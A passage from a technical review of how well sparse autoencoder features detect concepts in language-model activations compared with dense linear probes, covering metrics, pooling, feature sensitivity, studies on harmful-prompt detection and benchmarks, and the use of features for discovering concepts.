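Accuracy can also hide what kind of mistakes a feature makes. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 1,000 texts, and a feature fires on 80 of those and on 45 others. If we predict "present" whenever the feature fires, the results are as follows:

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 80 | 20 |
| Concept absent | 45 | 855 |

Recall is the share of texts with the concept that the feature finds, and precision is the share of its firings that are correct. F1 combines the two:

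$$\text{recall} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.80, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{80}{80+45} = 0.64$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64+0.80} = 0.71$$

The accuracy is (80 + 855)/1,000 = 0.935, which sounds excellent. But always answering "no" gives 0.90 and finds nothing.

Which score to use depends on what the feature is for:

- If someone wants to find every text about a dangerous subject and will read whatever the feature flags, recall matters most. Here they would read 125 texts and miss 20.
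- If a program acts on each firing without a human check, precision matters most. Here more than a third of its actions would be mistakes.
- If the question is whether the feature stands for the concept, both matter. Gurnee and colleagues use F1 for this purpose.
- Accuracy is adequate when the classes are about equal in size and both kinds of mistake cost the same.

Precision and recall also help explain why a unit doesn't match a concept. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, low precision with high recall is a sign that the unit is polysemantic or represents something more general than the concept. High precision with low recall suggests that it represents something more specific, such as French nouns rather than French text in general. Reading the 45 false alarms and the 20 misses would show which explanation applies.

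AUC compares every positive text with every negative one and needs no threshold. In the example, AUC is 0.875 if we use only whether the feature fired and count ties as half. Using the strength of the activations could raise it to 0.895 at most, because the 20 missed positives have an activation of zero and tie with the 855 negatives on which the feature did not fire.

AUC does not depend on how common the concept is, but precision does. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 texts contained the concept, and the feature still fired on 80% of positives and 5% of negatives. It would then fire on 8 texts with the concept and about 50 without it. AUC would stay at 0.875, but precision would fall from 0.64 to 0.14.

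A detector with a nearly perfect AUC can still make a noticeable number of mistakes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, for which the true features are known. Ordinary linear probes trained to detect 4,096 of these features had a mean AUC of 0.9999 but a mean F1 of 0.974, even with a separate threshold tuned for each feature. The best autoencoder's features reached an F1 of about 0.88.

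### What a single feature tests

With $k = 1$, logistic regression only chooses a threshold on $\bar{z}$ and which side of it counts as "present". If the weight is positive, it predicts "present" when $w\bar{z} + b > 0$, or equivalently when $\bar{z} > -b/w$. The separation between texts must therefore come mostly from the feature itself, so a good score is direct evidence that one feature tracks the concept.

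With more features, the probe can construct a concept that no single feature represents. For example, an autoencoder might have a feature for Romance languages and separate features for Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Romanian, but none for French. A probe with k = 5 could detect French quite well by giving the Romance feature a positive weight and the other four negative weights. But someone browsing the features would not find one for French, and no single feature could be ablated to remove French.

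A low score at k = 1 is harder to interpret. The concept may be missing from the autoencoder, or it may be split among several narrower features. Comparing several values of k helps distinguish these cases. In SAEBench, the autoencoders' advantage over principal components grew substantially from k = 1 to k = 5, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may be especially good at concepts that need several features. As k grows further, the probe becomes more like a dense probe and provides less information about individual features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, some as hard as predicting which headlines made the front page.

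The single-feature score can also be high for autoencoders that do poorly on other metrics. In SAEBench, the best results at k = 1 came from ReLU autoencoders with 65,000 features and an L0 above 200, although the ReLU design did worse than the others on most of the remaining metrics.

### Thresholds

A detector can ignore weak activations by using a threshold above zero. Suppose that raising it in the earlier example had these effects:

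| Threshold | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 45 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.935 |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.956 |
| 5 | 40 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.938 |

Every row uses the same feature, but its score would be 0.76 in a paper that reports F1 at the best threshold and 0.71 in one that counts every firing. Accuracy is slightly higher in the last row than in the first, even though only half as many of the positive texts are found. Logistic regression fits its threshold to the training labels, and giving positive examples more weight in the loss lowers the threshold, which favours recall. The threshold, like the features, must be chosen without using the test texts.

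### Pooling

Pooling decides whether a brief, strong activation counts for more than a long, weak one. The following invented texts have 100 tokens each:

| Concept | Text | Activation | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Biography that says "nurse" once | 12 on 1 token | 0.12 | 12 |
| Nurse | Biography of a hospital manager | 0.5 on 40 tokens | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| French | French article | 3 on 80 tokens | 2.4 | 3 |
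| French | English article with a French quotation | 4 on 3 tokens | 0.12 | 4 |

The mean wrongly ranks the manager above the nurse, and the maximum wrongly ranks the English article above the French one, but each ranks the other pair correctly. The maximum generally suits concepts that a single word can reveal, while the mean suits properties of the whole text. Most of SAEBench's tasks test properties of the whole text, such as language, topic and product category, which may be why the mean did slightly better there.

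Only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text, because the language model processes each token without using later ones. Using this activation suits prompts whose answer depends on all the preceding text. But the feature will miss a concept from the middle of a long text if the model has not carried that information forward to the end.

Taking the maximum also means that an error on any single token can cause a false alarm for the whole text. If a feature fires wrongly on 1% of tokens, and these errors are independent, it will fire wrongly at least once in 72% of 128-token texts. To keep false alarms below 2% of texts, the error rate per token would have to be about 0.01%. A detector that uses the maximum therefore usually needs a high threshold.

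Pooling also loses where in the text the feature fired. Gurnee and colleagues note that an average over a French passage cannot distinguish a unit for French nouns from one for French verbs, because almost any French passage contains both. Telling them apart requires looking at activations on individual tokens.

### Where in the activation range the signal lies

A high threshold ignores most tokens that belong to the concept, which would be a serious loss if weak activations were informative. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they are, using images and texts with labels on individual tokens. It mostly covers concept vectors, which are directions that represent a concept, such as the weights of a linear classifier. A token's score is the dot product of its activation with the vector.

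Most token scores were uninformative. On a set of labelled images, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens belonging to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens outside it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that level. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators. Their detector predicts that a concept is present if a text or image contains at least one, which amounts to comparing the highest token score with a threshold.

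They then varied the threshold. Let $\delta$ be the share of tokens inside the concept whose scores exceed the threshold. For most concepts, F1 was highest with $\delta$ between 5% and 10%, and lower thresholds produced too many false alarms. A threshold that misses at least 90% of the relevant tokens can still detect the concept in many texts, because a text usually has several such tokens. If each of 20 relevant tokens had an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, at least one would do so in 88% of texts.

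Goldberg and colleagues trace this pattern to attention. They analyse a simplified attention component that responds to a concept's direction and writes its output along the same direction. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the difference between two tokens' scores at layer $\ell$, then

$$\Delta_{\ell+1} = (1 + \lambda\gamma V)\,\Delta_\ell$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants for the strength of the component and $V$ is a weighted variance of the scores. Differences therefore grow from layer to layer. If a few scores are already much higher than the rest, the differences among the high scores grow fastest.

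Autoencoder features were an exception. Goldberg and colleagues tested them on an image model and on Gemma, using the best feature for each concept. The table gives F1 for three of their datasets: photographs (COCO), student essays labelled by type of argument (PERSUADE) and short texts labelled by emotion (GoEmotions). The linear classifiers come from a different language model, so the useful comparison is between pooling methods within a row.

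| Dataset | Detector | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Linear classifier | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| COCO | Autoencoder feature | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| PERSUADE | Linear classifier | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| PERSUADE | Autoencoder feature | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GoEmotions | Linear classifier | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| GoEmotions | Autoencoder feature | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

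The maximum beat the mean by 0.13 to 0.17 for the linear classifiers, but the two were practically equal for autoencoder features, where F1 also changed little with $\delta$. Goldberg and colleagues say this is probably because sparse training has already suppressed the weak activations, which leaves less noise for a high threshold to remove, but they did not test this explanation directly. On this evidence, the advice to use only the strongest 5–10% of activations applies to ordinary concept vectors but not to autoencoder features. The last token did worst for both kinds of detector, which is unsurprising for concepts that can appear anywhere in a text or image.

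### Missed cases and feature sensitivity

No threshold can recover the 20 texts in the earlier example on which the feature does not fire. Researchers can easily overlook such misses because they usually judge a feature by the texts on which it does fire. Even if all of those texts are about watermelons, the feature may not fire on every mention of watermelons.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. To estimate it, they collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts, and count how many of the ten activate the feature.

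The prompt contains the passages but no description of the feature. If it included a description and the feature didn't fire on a new text, either the feature could have gaps or the description could be too broad. In early trials, adding descriptions also made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

The main test used a million-feature autoencoder from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Most features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of their ten new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. Ten texts is a small sample, so some of these low scores will be due to chance. But if every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.86 and the ten outcomes were independent, only about 10 of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less.

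Poor imitations by the language model could also explain some of the gaps, but most are real. Tian and colleagues showed human judges 62 of the texts that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with real activating passages and unrelated texts, without telling them which were which. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's activating passages, compared with 83% of the real ones, and only one of the 62 as unrelated.

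Average sensitivity was lower in wider autoencoders, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell with width for all seven designs in the SAEBench collection, including Matryoshka autoencoders. At a given width, autoencoders with a higher L0 had more sensitive features. One known cause of missed cases is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some examples.

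Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any feature that had fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, or that often stopped firing when the passage was cut to about 20 tokens. These two filters removed 51% of the features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million, so the results provide little evidence about rare features or those that depend on long contexts.

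Sensitivity measures how often a feature fires on texts like its own activating passages, so unlike recall, it requires no labels. A feature that fires on every mention of watermelons has high sensitivity but low recall for "fruit". If recall is low and sensitivity is high, the feature probably represents something narrower than the concept, and adding related features may fill the gap. If both are low, the feature often misses even texts like its own best examples, so its failure to fire is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Sensitivity also doesn't account for false alarms, and a feature that fired on every token would score 1.0, so it needs to be paired with a measure of precision.

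## Feature-based detectors compared with ordinary classifiers

An encoder computes its features from the activation, so the features cannot contain information about a text that the activation lacks. They usually contain less, because the autoencoder does not reconstruct the activation perfectly. Features can therefore beat a dense probe at detecting a concept only if a classifier can learn more easily from them. Several research groups have compared the two, mostly on Google's Gemma 2 models, and in most cases the dense probe did at least as well.

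### Why features might have an advantage

In research notes from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind's interpretability team distinguish three things a classifier can learn from its training data. Noise is a pattern that exists only in the training examples. A spurious correlation also holds for new texts from the same source, but not for texts from elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. For example, all the nurses' biographies in a training set might come from one website that prints a phone number at the end of each page. A classifier that relies on phone numbers would do well on new pages from that website but fail on pages from any other.

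A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, so with 20 training texts it can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. A probe on one feature fits only a weight and a constant. If the autoencoder has a clean feature for nurses, a few examples might be enough to find it, and a few wrong labels would hardly move the probe's threshold. Phone numbers would have their own feature, which the classifier could leave out. Both Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues hoped to find this kind of advantage.

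The argument is weakened by the need to find the right feature. With five positive and five negative examples, an unrelated feature whose activation varies from text to text has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking every positive above every negative. Among 1,000 such features, about four would do so by chance, and about four more would rank them in exactly the opposite order, which a classifier can use by giving the feature a negative weight. A small classifier can therefore still overfit through the choice of its inputs.

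### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising happy tweets, basketball players and sentences that follow logically from others. They used the activation at the last token of each prompt in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Five kinds of classifier on the full activations served as baselines:

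- Logistic regression, the usual dense probe.
- Logistic regression on the principal components of the activations.
- Nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the training texts with the most similar activations.
- XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.
- A multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network.

The feature probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features with the largest mean difference. The features came from autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features.

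To avoid picking a winner by its test score, Kantamneni and colleagues use a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". It imitates a practitioner who has several methods available and must choose one before seeing the test data. Let $B$ be the set of baselines and $F$ the set of feature probes. From any set $S$, the practitioner picks the method with the best AUC on validation data:

$$m^*(S) = \underset{m \in S}{\arg\max}\ \text{AUC}_{\text{val}}(m)$$

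The benefit of having feature probes in the quiver is then

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B \cup F)\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B)\big)$$

With invented scores for one dataset, the calculation looks like this:

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Feature probe | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Adding the feature probe to the options changes the practitioner's pick from logistic regression, which gets 0.90, to the feature probe, which gets 0.89, so $\Delta = -0.01$. If the practitioner chose by test score instead, $\Delta$ could never be negative, because adding a method cannot lower the best test score.

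Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose a feature probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Average test AUC fell slightly compared with a quiver of baselines alone. This was no surprise to Kantamneni and colleagues, since a dense probe has little trouble finding the true signal in a large, clean dataset. They expected features to help more in four harder situations:

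| Situation | What they varied | How they compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Unbalanced classes | Share of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Quiver of arrows |
| Noisy labels | Share of training labels flipped at random, from 0 to 50% | Logistic regression against one feature probe |
| Shifted data | Language, wording or type of name in the test texts of eight datasets | Logistic regression against one feature probe |

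Choosing a method by its validation score is unsuitable when labels are noisy or when the test data come from a different source than the training data. Noisy labels also corrupt the validation data, and validation data from the original source cannot show which method will perform best on data from the new one.

The practitioner chose features on up to 40 datasets in a given situation, but they gave no meaningful average improvement at any training-set size, class balance or noise level. When the test data differed in distribution from the training data, the feature probe often generalised worse than logistic regression.

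The last result is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that features represent concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues considered whether the probe might rely on irrelevant features, or whether the relevant features might themselves fail on the shifted texts. To test the first possibility, they removed the features whose descriptions o1 had ranked as least relevant. On two of three tasks, reducing the probe from eight features to one raised AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052. They concluded that the third task needed all eight.

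These gains are small next to the losses from the shift, such as the living-room feature's fall in AUC from 0.99 to 0.64 on French translations. When GPT-4o translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was more active on the English version than on any other. Here, the second explanation is clearly right: the feature represents an English phrase rather than the broader concept it seemed to represent.

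The study's design puts features at some disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there, but a concept might have a clean feature at one layer and none at another. A dense probe can compensate for a poor layer by combining many weakly related directions, which a probe on 16 features cannot do. The baselines also used five kinds of classifier, while the feature probes used only one. On the other hand, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the autoencoders with the highest L0 after comparing average test scores, which gives features a small advantage. They add that even the model's true features might improve only slightly on an ordinary linear probe, so failure at this task does not show that the features are wrong.

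### The dispute over pooling

A few months earlier, in October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported more encouraging results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless prompts about biology. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test data included several synthetic sets and one written by people. The team tested an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the autoencoders on extra biology text.

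Features did as well as the full activations or slightly better on the synthetic sets, provided the classifier received each feature's maximum over all tokens. On the human-written prompts, the full activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet, and in the smaller model, using the last token's features worked better than taking the maximum. Bricken and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the classifier may have overfitted to the synthetic prompts, since taking the maximum gives it about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

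Feature-based classifiers had their clearest success on a synthetic dataset translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. They reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for classifiers using activations. The living-room test had the opposite result, but it relied on one feature from a general-purpose autoencoder, while the classifier here could combine many features from an autoencoder trained on extra text about the subject.

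Bricken and colleagues also combined the features with the error term by training a second classifier on the error term alone. This closed the gap where features had done worse than activations. The error term alone did about as well as either the features or the activations, a result they did not investigate further. One possible explanation they mention is shrinkage, in which features are systematically too weak and part of each one stays in the error term. They present these findings as preliminary and call the full activations a strong baseline.

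Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the baseline was weaker than it looked. To make the comparison fair, Bricken and colleagues had taken the maximum of each activation coordinate across tokens, as they did for each feature. But individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, and their maxima may come from different tokens, so the resulting vector need not represent anything. Taking the maximum makes more sense for features, since each is supposed to have its own meaning.

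A better way to pool activations is to let the classifier learn which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention-pooled probe with two vectors, $q$ and $v$. For a text with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{s=1}^{n} e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token receives, and $v$ measures the evidence for the concept at that token. Suppose a text has three tokens with $x_t \cdot q$ equal to 0, 0 and 4, and $x_t \cdot v$ equal to 0.2, −0.1 and 3. The weights are about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, so almost all of the score comes from the third token, and the score is about 2.9 rather than the 1.0 that a plain average would give.

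The choice of baseline changed the result considerably:

| Feature probes | Baselines | Share of datasets on which features won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Better of last token and attention pooling on validation data | 8.7% |

The second row compares classifiers that use the whole text with classifiers that use only its last token, so it mixes the benefit of features with the benefit of pooling. In the third row, both sides can pool. The paper says this experiment used 60 datasets, but no whole number out of 60 gives these percentages, which match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. With counts this small, the exact shares are uncertain, but features won a minority of the datasets in every comparison, and more than half of the apparent gain from pooling disappeared once the baselines could pool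 too.

Kantamneni and colleagues could not test the Anthropic dataset itself, so it may be one of the minority on which feature-based classifiers outperform ordinary ones. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both feature-based and ordinary classifiers.

### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues studied in detail the single task of recognising prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. They wanted a task that matters in practice to people outside interpretability research, and one on which features might have an advantage over dense probes.

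The training set combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. The team rewrote some prompts to disguise a harmful request and others to make harmful-looking text innocuous. The shifted test set came from different collections and used different rewriting methods, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise the training methods would fail on it. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 shifted test prompts. The language model was the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, again at layer 20.

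A dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single feature did not fit the training set. About 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts from the same sources, but they did worse than the dense probe on the shifted prompts, where the team had predicted they would do better. It made little difference whether the team chose the features by mean difference or with a sparsity penalty on the classifier's weights. Pooling also mattered less than in the Anthropic study, and the team suggests this is because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the token that ends the user's turn.

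Detectors built on the original Gemma Scope autoencoders may have performed worse than the dense probe because the autoencoders were not trained on any of the model's own replies in conversations. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap. Training new autoencoders from scratch on chat data gave similar results. Adding the classifier's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data did not help significantly, so a shortage of relevant text is probably not the whole explanation.

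The team also trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions. This probe could use every dimension, so it did not depend on choosing the right features. The table shows how much worse it did than a dense probe on the original activations:

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | Test prompts from the same sources | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
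| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction was almost as good as the original on familiar prompts but clearly worse on shifted ones. The error term therefore probably contains some information that helps a classifier recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Testing only on familiar prompts would not have revealed the loss.

Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would need many features to represent it. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Spurious correlations may also have features as clean as those for the true signal, so preferring few features would not favour the true signal. The first explanation would suggest a basic limit of the method for this kind of task, while better training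 might fix the second problem. They suspect a mixture of these causes but cannot tell them apart.

Two aspects of the experiment weaken it as evidence. The team had used features to find and remove spurious differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and the dense probe benefited from this cleaning. The task was also so easy for the dense probe that features could at best have tied with it. Features would have a better chance to show an advantage on a test where dense probes fail.

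Partly because of this result, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would deprioritise fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being and work on other approaches. They did not think their experiment justified this by itself. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, and the scarcity of clear successes against good baselines. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they outperform other methods. They speculated that the field had invested too much in the method.

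They still expected autoencoders to help with exploring unexplained behaviour in models, saw value in research on why they fail, and did not commit to giving them up. But they found it hard to say how much one success or failure on a downstream task should change anyone's mind, since the task might suit the method well or badly. They were more confident about the dense probe, which they recommended as a way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

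### AxBench: features chosen by description or by labels

A dense probe requires labelled examples, whereas a user can look up a feature by its description and apply it immediately. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how well features chosen this way work for 500 concepts. Its concept-detection test, which is separate from its steering test, covers two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

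The concepts came from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini wrote texts expressing each concept. The negative examples were ordinary responses from the model under study. The test set also had harder negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples.

The simplest supervised detector was the difference in means. It subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones, which gives a direction $w$, and scores a new activation $x$ by the dot product $x \cdot w$. Averaged over the four layers, the main results were:

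| Detector | Use of the labelled examples | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Computes a direction | 0.942 |
| Dense probe | Fits a direction | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | None | 0.929 |
| Feature chosen by labels | Picks the feature with the highest training AUC | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | Fits a weight for each word | 0.914 |
| Feature chosen by description | None | 0.695 |

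The scores in the bottom row are surprisingly low, given that each concept was the description of the feature being tested. Many features could not reliably detect the concept they were supposed to represent. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the descriptions, which tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract properties. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to use autoencoders trained on the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one, but this mismatch cannot explain the low average, since the scores were even lower on Gemma-2-9B.

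Choosing the feature for each concept by labels instead of descriptions raised the mean AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap to the difference in means. Most of the gap therefore came from the descriptions, and for most concepts the autoencoder had a feature that could detect the concept well. Jørgensen and Hansen found something similar for steering, where labelling features from the tags on Stack Exchange posts worked better than using written descriptions. But with 144 labelled examples, computing a difference in means is easier than searching an autoencoder, and it scored slightly higher.

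The bag-of-words classifier uses no activations and did almost as well as the features chosen by labels. Synthetic texts about a concept evidently share a characteristic vocabulary, so this benchmark cannot show much about how well a detector recognises a concept in unusual wording. Wu and colleagues also tested a more realistic class balance, with only about 1% of examples positive. The methods ranked much the same, and the features chosen by description again did poorly.

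### The most favourable results

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more positive conclusion by giving the classifier all the features at once. They summed each feature's activation over the tokens of a text and replaced the sum by 1 if it exceeded 1 and by 0 otherwise:

$$F_j = \sum_t z_{tj}, \qquad b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_j > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

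A logistic regression then took as input the list of ones and zeros, with between 16,000 and 131,000 entries. The tasks included detecting harmful prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and toxic comments in several languages. The baselines were a dense probe on the last token and a classifier based on word frequencies.

Features often beat both baselines. In detecting toxic comments, they reached F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the dense probe, and the advantage persisted when Gallifant and colleagues reduced the training data. Features were also better at predicting whether the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B would answer a factual question correctly. Features from the smaller Gemma-2-2B predicted this nearly as well as the larger model's own features, so a small model could be useful for monitoring a large one.

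The advantage was less robust across languages. Classifiers trained on English comments lost 15–20% of their F1 score when tested on other languages. In a comparison that included such transfers, classifiers using the full set of features reached the highest scores, but those using only the 10 to 50 features with the largest mean difference scored higher on average and varied less.

Kantamneni and colleagues reply that the dense probe in this study used only the last token, while the features summarised the entire text. The same imbalance had produced the 19.6% win rate in their own experiment. They also tried replacing activations with ones and zeros on their datasets and found no significant benefit. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may depend on the task, since a few features can capture most of the relevant information in some datasets, while detecting toxicity in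 several languages may require many.

The reply is plausible but does not settle the matter. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that both papers examined pooling, so its presence alone cannot explain their different results. Attributing the difference to the baselines would require both papers to use the same model, data, feature selection and classifier. Gallifant and colleagues do not report an attention-pooled dense probe on the toxicity data, which would be a simple start.

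Even if the result holds up, it supports a different claim from the one that motivated sparse probes. A classifier with a weight for each of 131,000 features has far more weights than a dense probe. It may benefit from information in a convenient form, but a person cannot easily tell which concept it uses. Nor does the classifier show that any single feature represents toxicity.

### New combinations, and a case from physics

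Dense probes can also fail when the test data differ from the training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests linear probes and sparse autoencoders on combinations of active features withheld from training, and both generalise poorly. When features share dimensions, a straight boundary that separates a concept perfectly among the training combinations may fail on new ones. The paper favours sparse coding, which searches for the best few features separately for each activation instead of using a trained encoder. The strong performance of dense probes on harmful intent therefore may not carry over to every kind of unfamiliar data.

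In physics, researchers can sometimes check features against measurements instead of human labels. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* examines PolarBERT, a model trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector buried in the Antarctic ice. Neutrinos that interact in or near the ice produce flashes of light, which the model uses to estimate the direction each neutrino came from. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers, which the researchers decomposed into 1,024 features.

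The researchers' best feature fires on bright events with little noise. It separated these from dim, noisy events with an AUC of 0.911 on new data, and at least 0.79 after they matched the two groups on properties such as the number of light pulses. A version of this feature appeared in all four autoencoders they trained from different random starting points, and passed the full validation in three.

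Some other information was available only to dense probes. One probe predicted the size of the model's error in estimating direction (AUC 0.925), but no single feature passed validation for this purpose. Dense probes also explained 46–65% of the variance in measures of an event's shape, which no single feature recovered. Results also depended on the layer. An autoencoder on the second layer had a feature for depth in the detector (AUC 0.986), but the researchers found no such feature in the final layer. This supports the objection to testing all 113 language tasks at one layer.

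The features were still useful because they showed what information the model had stored without using it. Removing the feature for bright, clean events changed the average error in direction by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated features. The researchers therefore trained a new component on the full 256 numbers to predict the size of the error, and this component did rely on the bright-clean feature. The 20% of events that it rated most reliable had a median error in direction of 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when the same share was selected by the best single detector measurement.

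## Finding concepts and data errors that nobody has labelled

A dense probe needs labelled examples, so nobody can train one without first knowing what to look for. A researcher who wants to know why some headlines attract more clicks, or how a new language model differs from the previous one, has no concept to label yet. An autoencoder learns thousands of candidate concepts without labels, and the researcher can search them for those relevant to the question. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts in this way.

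### The argument from unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. Detecting basketball players and making a model more sycophantic both take a concept as input, since someone has to name it first, and features have mostly lost to simpler methods on such tasks. Finding out which concepts predict clicks on headlines gives concepts as output. These concepts are "unknown" only in the sense that a researcher might not know beforehand how they relate to the outcome. Everyone is familiar with surprise, for example, but a researcher might not know that headlines expressing it get more clicks.

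There are too many possible concepts to test them all. The features narrow them down to a list short enough to search and varied enough to have a good chance of containing the answer. Specific features also help. Peng and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and others in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model plans its rhymes in advance. A feature for animals in general would have left this unclear.

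Mistakes also matter less in discovery than in detection. Suppose 10% of popular headlines and 4% of unpopular ones mention protests, and a feature for protests fires on only half of the headlines that mention them. Its recall of 0.5 is poor for a detector, but it still fires on 5% of popular headlines and 2% of unpopular ones, which may be enough to put it near the top of a ranking of features. Once the researcher reads the feature's examples and thinks to check for protests, a person or a language model can label the headlines directly, without the activations, and find the full difference of 6 percentage points.

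This check removes false leads, but it cannot recover a concept that has no feature. The argument also does not show that autoencoders discover concepts better than other methods. Topic models, which group similar texts, and language models asked to compare texts can also suggest concepts that nobody had named, so autoencoders should be compared with them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work on known concepts more important, and that features may still prove useful there.

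### From a ranked list to a tested hypothesis

The usual procedure starts from two sets of texts, such as popular and unpopular headlines, and has four steps:

1. Rank the features by how well they separate the two sets, using the difference in mean activation or in how often they fire.
2. Read the descriptions and the most strongly activating texts of the top features. Existing descriptions can be wrong, so it is often worth writing new ones.
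3. State a hypothesis about the texts that does not mention the autoencoder, such as "popular headlines mention surprise more often".
4. Label new texts for the concept and test whether the difference is still there.

The last step needs new texts because the top features rank highly partly by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies autoencoders to social science, likewise pairs hypothesis generation with formal statistical testing. Its autoencoder was trained on separate text, so the features themselves cannot have been fitted to the data under study.

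Groups can also differ simply because they discuss different subjects. If one party's speeches are mostly about farming, features for crops will separate the parties without showing how they disagree about farming. The ranking step works with any statistical model, so a researcher can control for the subject of each speech, as *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) proposes.

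### Errors in two datasets

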